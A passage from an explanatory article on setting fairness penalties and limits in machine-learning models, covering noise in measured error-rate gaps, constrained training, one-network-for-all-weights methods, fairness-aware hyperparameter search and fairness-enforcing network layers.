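The user sets α between 0 (only accuracy matters) and 1 (only fairness matters). At α = 0.1, a model that halved the gap could lose up to 2.5 points of accuracy and still score at least as well as the unpenalised model. Accuracy has nine times the weight of fairness at this setting, but the accuracy term reaches 1 only after accuracy falls 45 points from the unpenalised model's 95%. Only 4% of patients in the study had the outcome.

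This may explain why α mattered so little. When the study averaged the gaps, weighted by group size, all ten values of α from 0.1 to 0.99 selected the same penalty weights. Using the largest gap in any group instead changed both the weights selected and the number of ill patients the model found, so the choice of gap measure mattered more than α.

### How noise limits the choice

The hospital measured its gaps on 2,000 ill patients in group A but only 200 in group B. For a rate p measured on n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With false negative rates of 20% and 30%, the standard error of the gap is

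√(0.20 × 0.80/2,000 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.034

or 3.4 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, about ±6.6 points, so the unpenalised model's true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

The intervals for the other rows are nearly as wide, so the hospital cannot tell a weight that gives a gap of 3 points from one that gives a gap of 6. It also cannot confirm that a model meets the 2-point limit, because a measured gap of 1 point has an interval of about ±6.4 points.

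Almost all of this uncertainty comes from group B. Unlimited data on group A would narrow the interval only from ±6.6 to about ±6.4 points. Narrowing it to ±2 would take about 11 times as many ill patients in each group.

Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because only patients who get different decisions affect the result. Suppose that when λ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the hospital finds eight ill patients in group B whom it had missed, and misses five whom it had found. In group A, the corresponding numbers are 30 and 60. The three-point difference between the gaps then has an interval of about ±3.7 points, so it could still be due to chance.

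Choosing the smallest measured gap makes the result look better than it is. Suppose ten candidate models all have a true gap of 6 points, and the measurements vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will average about 2.9 points, and the gap will seem to widen when the hospital uses the model on new patients. The procedure therefore ends with a single measurement on untouched data.

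When the intervals overlap this much, the hospital can reasonably treat the weights as tied on the gap and choose the most accurate one. It could also pool several years of records or label more cases from group B before it decides. If it has promised to keep the gap within a limit, it should compare that limit with the upper end of the interval instead of the measured gap.

### Letting training set the weight

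A developer who already has a gap limit can use constrained training instead of searching for λ. This method trains a model, measures the gap, raises λ if the gap is above the limit or lowers it if the gap is below, and repeats until the model meets the limit. In this setting, λ is called a multiplier.

For the population with normally distributed scores, suppose the limit on the gap is 5 points and each update adds to λ half of the gap minus the limit, both written as fractions. At λ = 0 the gap is 22 points, so the first update raises λ to 0.5 × (0.22 − 0.05) = 0.085. The gap is then 5.5 points, and λ rises to about 0.088, where the gap settles at 5 points.

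Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this idea into a method that works with any classifier that can be trained on weighted examples. The method converts the fairness limits into a penalty for each possible decision about each person, which depends on the person's group and label. An ordinary training program then minimises the total penalty. The exponentiated gradient rule updates the multipliers, raising those for the limits that the model breaks most. These steps repeat until neither a new model nor new multipliers would improve the result by more than a small preset amount.

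The result is a mixture of all the models trained along the way. The program picks one of them at random for each person, so two identical patients could get different decisions. The method limits how far each group's error rate may be from the overall rate, so a limit of 5 points can allow a gap of up to 10 points between two groups.

Agarwal and colleagues tested limits on disparity from 0.001 to 0.1 on Adult, COMPAS, the Law School data and a Dutch census, using logistic regression and boosted trees. On the test data, their method matched or beat group-specific thresholds and two ways of changing the data, within statistical uncertainty. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little effect on accuracy. The Dutch census had the largest relative increase in error.

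"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" also tests a grid of multipliers, which yields a single model instead of a mixture. The grid's test results were very close to those of the full method, exponentiated gradient. But for equalized odds, the grid needs two dimensions with two groups and six with four groups, which the paper considered too much computation. Exponentiated gradient avoids the grid but trains many models for each limit on the error-rate gap.

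The method can also produce a useless model that satisfies the limit. In the kidney study, an exponentiated-gradient model with a limit of 0.01 found only 4% of the patients who developed end-stage disease. The grid version found 83%, but its accuracy was 40%.

### Why a limit may be easier to set than a weight

Cotter and colleagues argue that a limit is easier for a developer to work with than a penalty weight. A requirement to find 80% of the positives in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are. Penalty weights can interfere with one another, so adding a penalty for one country may force the developer to adjust all the other weights.

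Their method also reduces the problem of unreliable surrogates. Updating the model requires a smooth surrogate, but updating the multiplier does not, so that step can use the counted error rates. If the surrogate is zero while the real gap still exceeds its limit, the multiplier keeps rising. For networks, the process may never settle and can swing between very different models, so the last model may be poor. Cotter and colleagues therefore combine the models into a random mixture, which needs at most one more model than there are limits.

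The tests used equal opportunity with four groups, black, white, male and female. On Adult, each group's true positive rate had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. On COMPAS, no group's rate could be more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate. The table shows by how much the worst group violated the limit.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Beyond the limit, validation | Beyond the limit, test |
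|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 14.3% | 6.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Adult, constrained | 14.3% | 0.2 points | 5.6 points |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 31.1% | 21.4 points | 10.8 points |
| COMPAS, constrained | 31.7% | 8.5 points | 1.1 points |

On COMPAS, the constraint removed most of the excess and raised error by 0.6 points. When the team used a smooth surrogate for both steps, error rose to 36.8% and the worst group was still 2.8 points beyond the limit.

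On Adult, the improvement on the validation data disappeared on the test data. Cotter and colleagues point out that the validation set had only 42 black people with a positive label, so one person changes that group's true positive rate by 2.4 points. A simpler version of their method, with the same test error, exceeded the limit by only 0.6 points on the test data. Constrained training removes the need to search for λ, but it is no better than a sweep at measuring a gap from a few dozen people.

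### One model for every weight

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, reduce the computation needed for a sweep by adapting a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO) to train one network for all values of λ. The network receives λ as an extra input, which changes the scale and offset of its internal values. During training, the program repeatedly draws λ at random, and the network learns to minimise prediction loss plus λ times the penalty for whichever value it receives. Afterwards, the developer can enter any λ and get the corresponding predictions without more training.

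In the experiments, the YOTO network took about 105 minutes to train. An ordinary sweep took about 100 minutes for each of 40 models, or 67 hours in total. The curves from the two approaches agreed closely on Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and the Jigsaw comments.

Taufiq and colleagues also put a confidence band around the curve. For each λ, they calculate intervals for the model's accuracy and gap on calibration data held out from training. The simplest formula for accuracy gives ±√(ln(2/α)/2n), where n is the number of records and α is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 records and α = 0.05, this is ±3.0 points. The same formula gives ±9.6 points for the false negative rate of a group with 200 ill patients.

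If a model is at least 88% accurate and its gap is at most 9 points, the smallest achievable gap at that accuracy can't be above 9 points, which gives the upper edge of the band. This holds even if the YOTO network is badly trained, although the band will then be wider than necessary.

The lower edge is harder to establish, because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues train two ordinary penalised models as a check and move the lower edge down if either beats the YOTO curve. This changed two of their 12 curves. Including the two extra models, the whole process takes about five hours, a thirteenth of the time for the full sweep.

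The band can show when an apparent difference between methods is only noise. On COMPAS, the same network tested on two samples gave two curves. One looked clearly worse at accuracies between 62% and 66%, but both fell within the band.

The table shows how often other methods' results had a larger gap than the band allows at their level of accuracy. It covers all four datasets and three fairness criteria.

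| Method | Share of results worse than the band |
|---|---|
| Separately trained penalised networks | 2% |
| Average-score penalty | 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training | 21% |
| A correction applied after training | 35% |
| Adversarial training | 45% |

At most 3% of any method's results were better than the band, which suggests that its lower edge was not set too high. That edge depends on a judgement about how close the YOTO network is to the best possible model. The guarantee also applies to each accuracy level separately, not to the whole curve. A developer with little data may not have enough to set aside for calibration, and Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the band can then be too wide to be useful.

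### Searching over λ and everything else

Developers already search over model types, sizes and learning rates, and λ can be one more setting in the same search. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, developed Fairband for this purpose at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. It gives each candidate the score

α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness

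where both measures run from 0 to 1. It saves time by dropping weak candidates early. In one round, for example, it trains 81 candidates on 1.2% of the training data and keeps the best 27. These train on 3.7%, the best nine train on 11%, and so on until a single candidate trains on all the data. With typical settings, a search of this kind tries 128 candidates in the time that random search needs for 21.

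If the user does not choose α, Fairband sets it from the average fairness and accuracy of the candidates so far:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy) + 0.5

If the averages are 0.5 and 0.8, α is 0.35, which directs the search towards fairer models. This helps the search cover more of the frontier, but it is a poor basis for the final choice, because measuring fairness as a ratio of error rates instead of one minus the gap would change α even if nobody's view of the trade-off had changed. Cruz and colleagues say that the model's stakeholders should decide which trade-off to use.

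On Adult, one of thousands of models trained with different settings was 0.8% less accurate than the most accurate model but 44.8% fairer. A later version of the work, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), tested the approach on public datasets and on detecting fraud in bank account applications. On average, fairness rose by 111% and predictive performance fell by 6%, with no extra training time. The fairness gain is hard to interpret without the starting ratio, since 111% could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.21 or from 0.4 to 0.84. The paper also suggests basing α on what an organisation would pay to avoid one false positive, which is a form of the harm rule.

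Cruz and colleagues also found that ordinary models with well-chosen settings could beat exponentiated-gradient models on both accuracy and fairness. Boosted trees did so on the fraud data, and neural networks on Adult. A developer who sweeps λ for a single type of model could miss these options.

Dropping candidates early is risky because a model with a good trade-off after a little training may not have one after full training. With 30,000 training records, the first 81 candidates would each train on about 360 of them. Gaps in error rates vary more between runs than accuracy does, so the search could discard a good value of λ by chance.

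### Building the limit into the network

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* replaces the penalty with a final layer that enforces the limit. The layer adjusts the network's raw outputs for a batch of people by the smallest total squared distance that brings the groups' average outputs within the limit. The network trains with the layer in place, so it can adapt to these adjustments.

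Suppose a batch has 1,800 people from group A with an average output of 1.0 and 200 from group B with an average of 0.4. To make the averages equal, the layer lowers every output in A by 0.06 and raises every output in B by 0.54. Shifting a whole group's outputs by the same amount has the same effect as changing its cut-off, so the layer acts like a group-specific threshold. It requires each person's group as an input when the model is in use, and the same legal objections apply.

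The 2026 study compared the layer with two kinds of penalty. The tuned penalty used the smallest λ that met the limit on validation data, following the gap-limit rule. The strict penalty used a very large fixed λ, such as 1,000 or 5,000.

The strict penalty failed on a dataset of 2,102 small-business loans. The model met the limit in all 25 random splits, but only by making the same prediction for every loan. The researchers left the tuned penalty out of this test because they could not find a usable weight, λ. Small increases in λ often made the model predict the same outcome for every loan, and the amount by which it exceeded the limit varied widely between validation and test data.

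In another test, the task was to predict the hourly wages of 1,200 employees while keeping the average error close to zero in each of ten groups. A penalty with λ = 1 kept the average error within the limit in one group, λ = 10 did so in nine and λ = 100 in all ten. The layer also met the limit in all ten groups, and its squared error was lower. The squared error at λ = 100 was 12% higher than the layer's.

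The difference was largest on photographs. With the layer, accuracy was 81–92% at detecting smiles in CelebA, depending on the network, and 67–81% at telling whether people in another collection were over 30. With either kind of penalty, accuracy was about 50% on smiles and 55% on age, little better than guessing. The limits were extremely tight, at 0.001 and 0.0001 in average log-odds. With limits ten times looser, the tuned penalty reached 50–71% on smiles but stayed at 55% on age.

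The layer had the lowest test error on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic regression datasets, depending on the batch sizes. With large batches, the tuned penalty left a gap above the limit on 11 datasets, although the researchers had chosen λ to meet the limit on validation data. On seven of those 11, the gap was at least seven times the limit.

The layer must adjust people's predictions in batches, and small batches give it few options. On CelebA, one network's accuracy was 89% with batches of 128 people and 77% with batches of four. With small batches, the method also guarantees the limit only on average over a long series of predictions.

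These experiments are strong evidence against using a penalty to enforce near-exact equality, but weaker evidence about the moderate reductions that are the goal of most sweeps. The loan and photograph experiments used squared penalties, which need an enormous weight to meet such a tight limit. The limits also applied to average outputs, in most cases regardless of the true label, so the study does not show how well the layer closes gaps in error rates calculated by counting mistakes.
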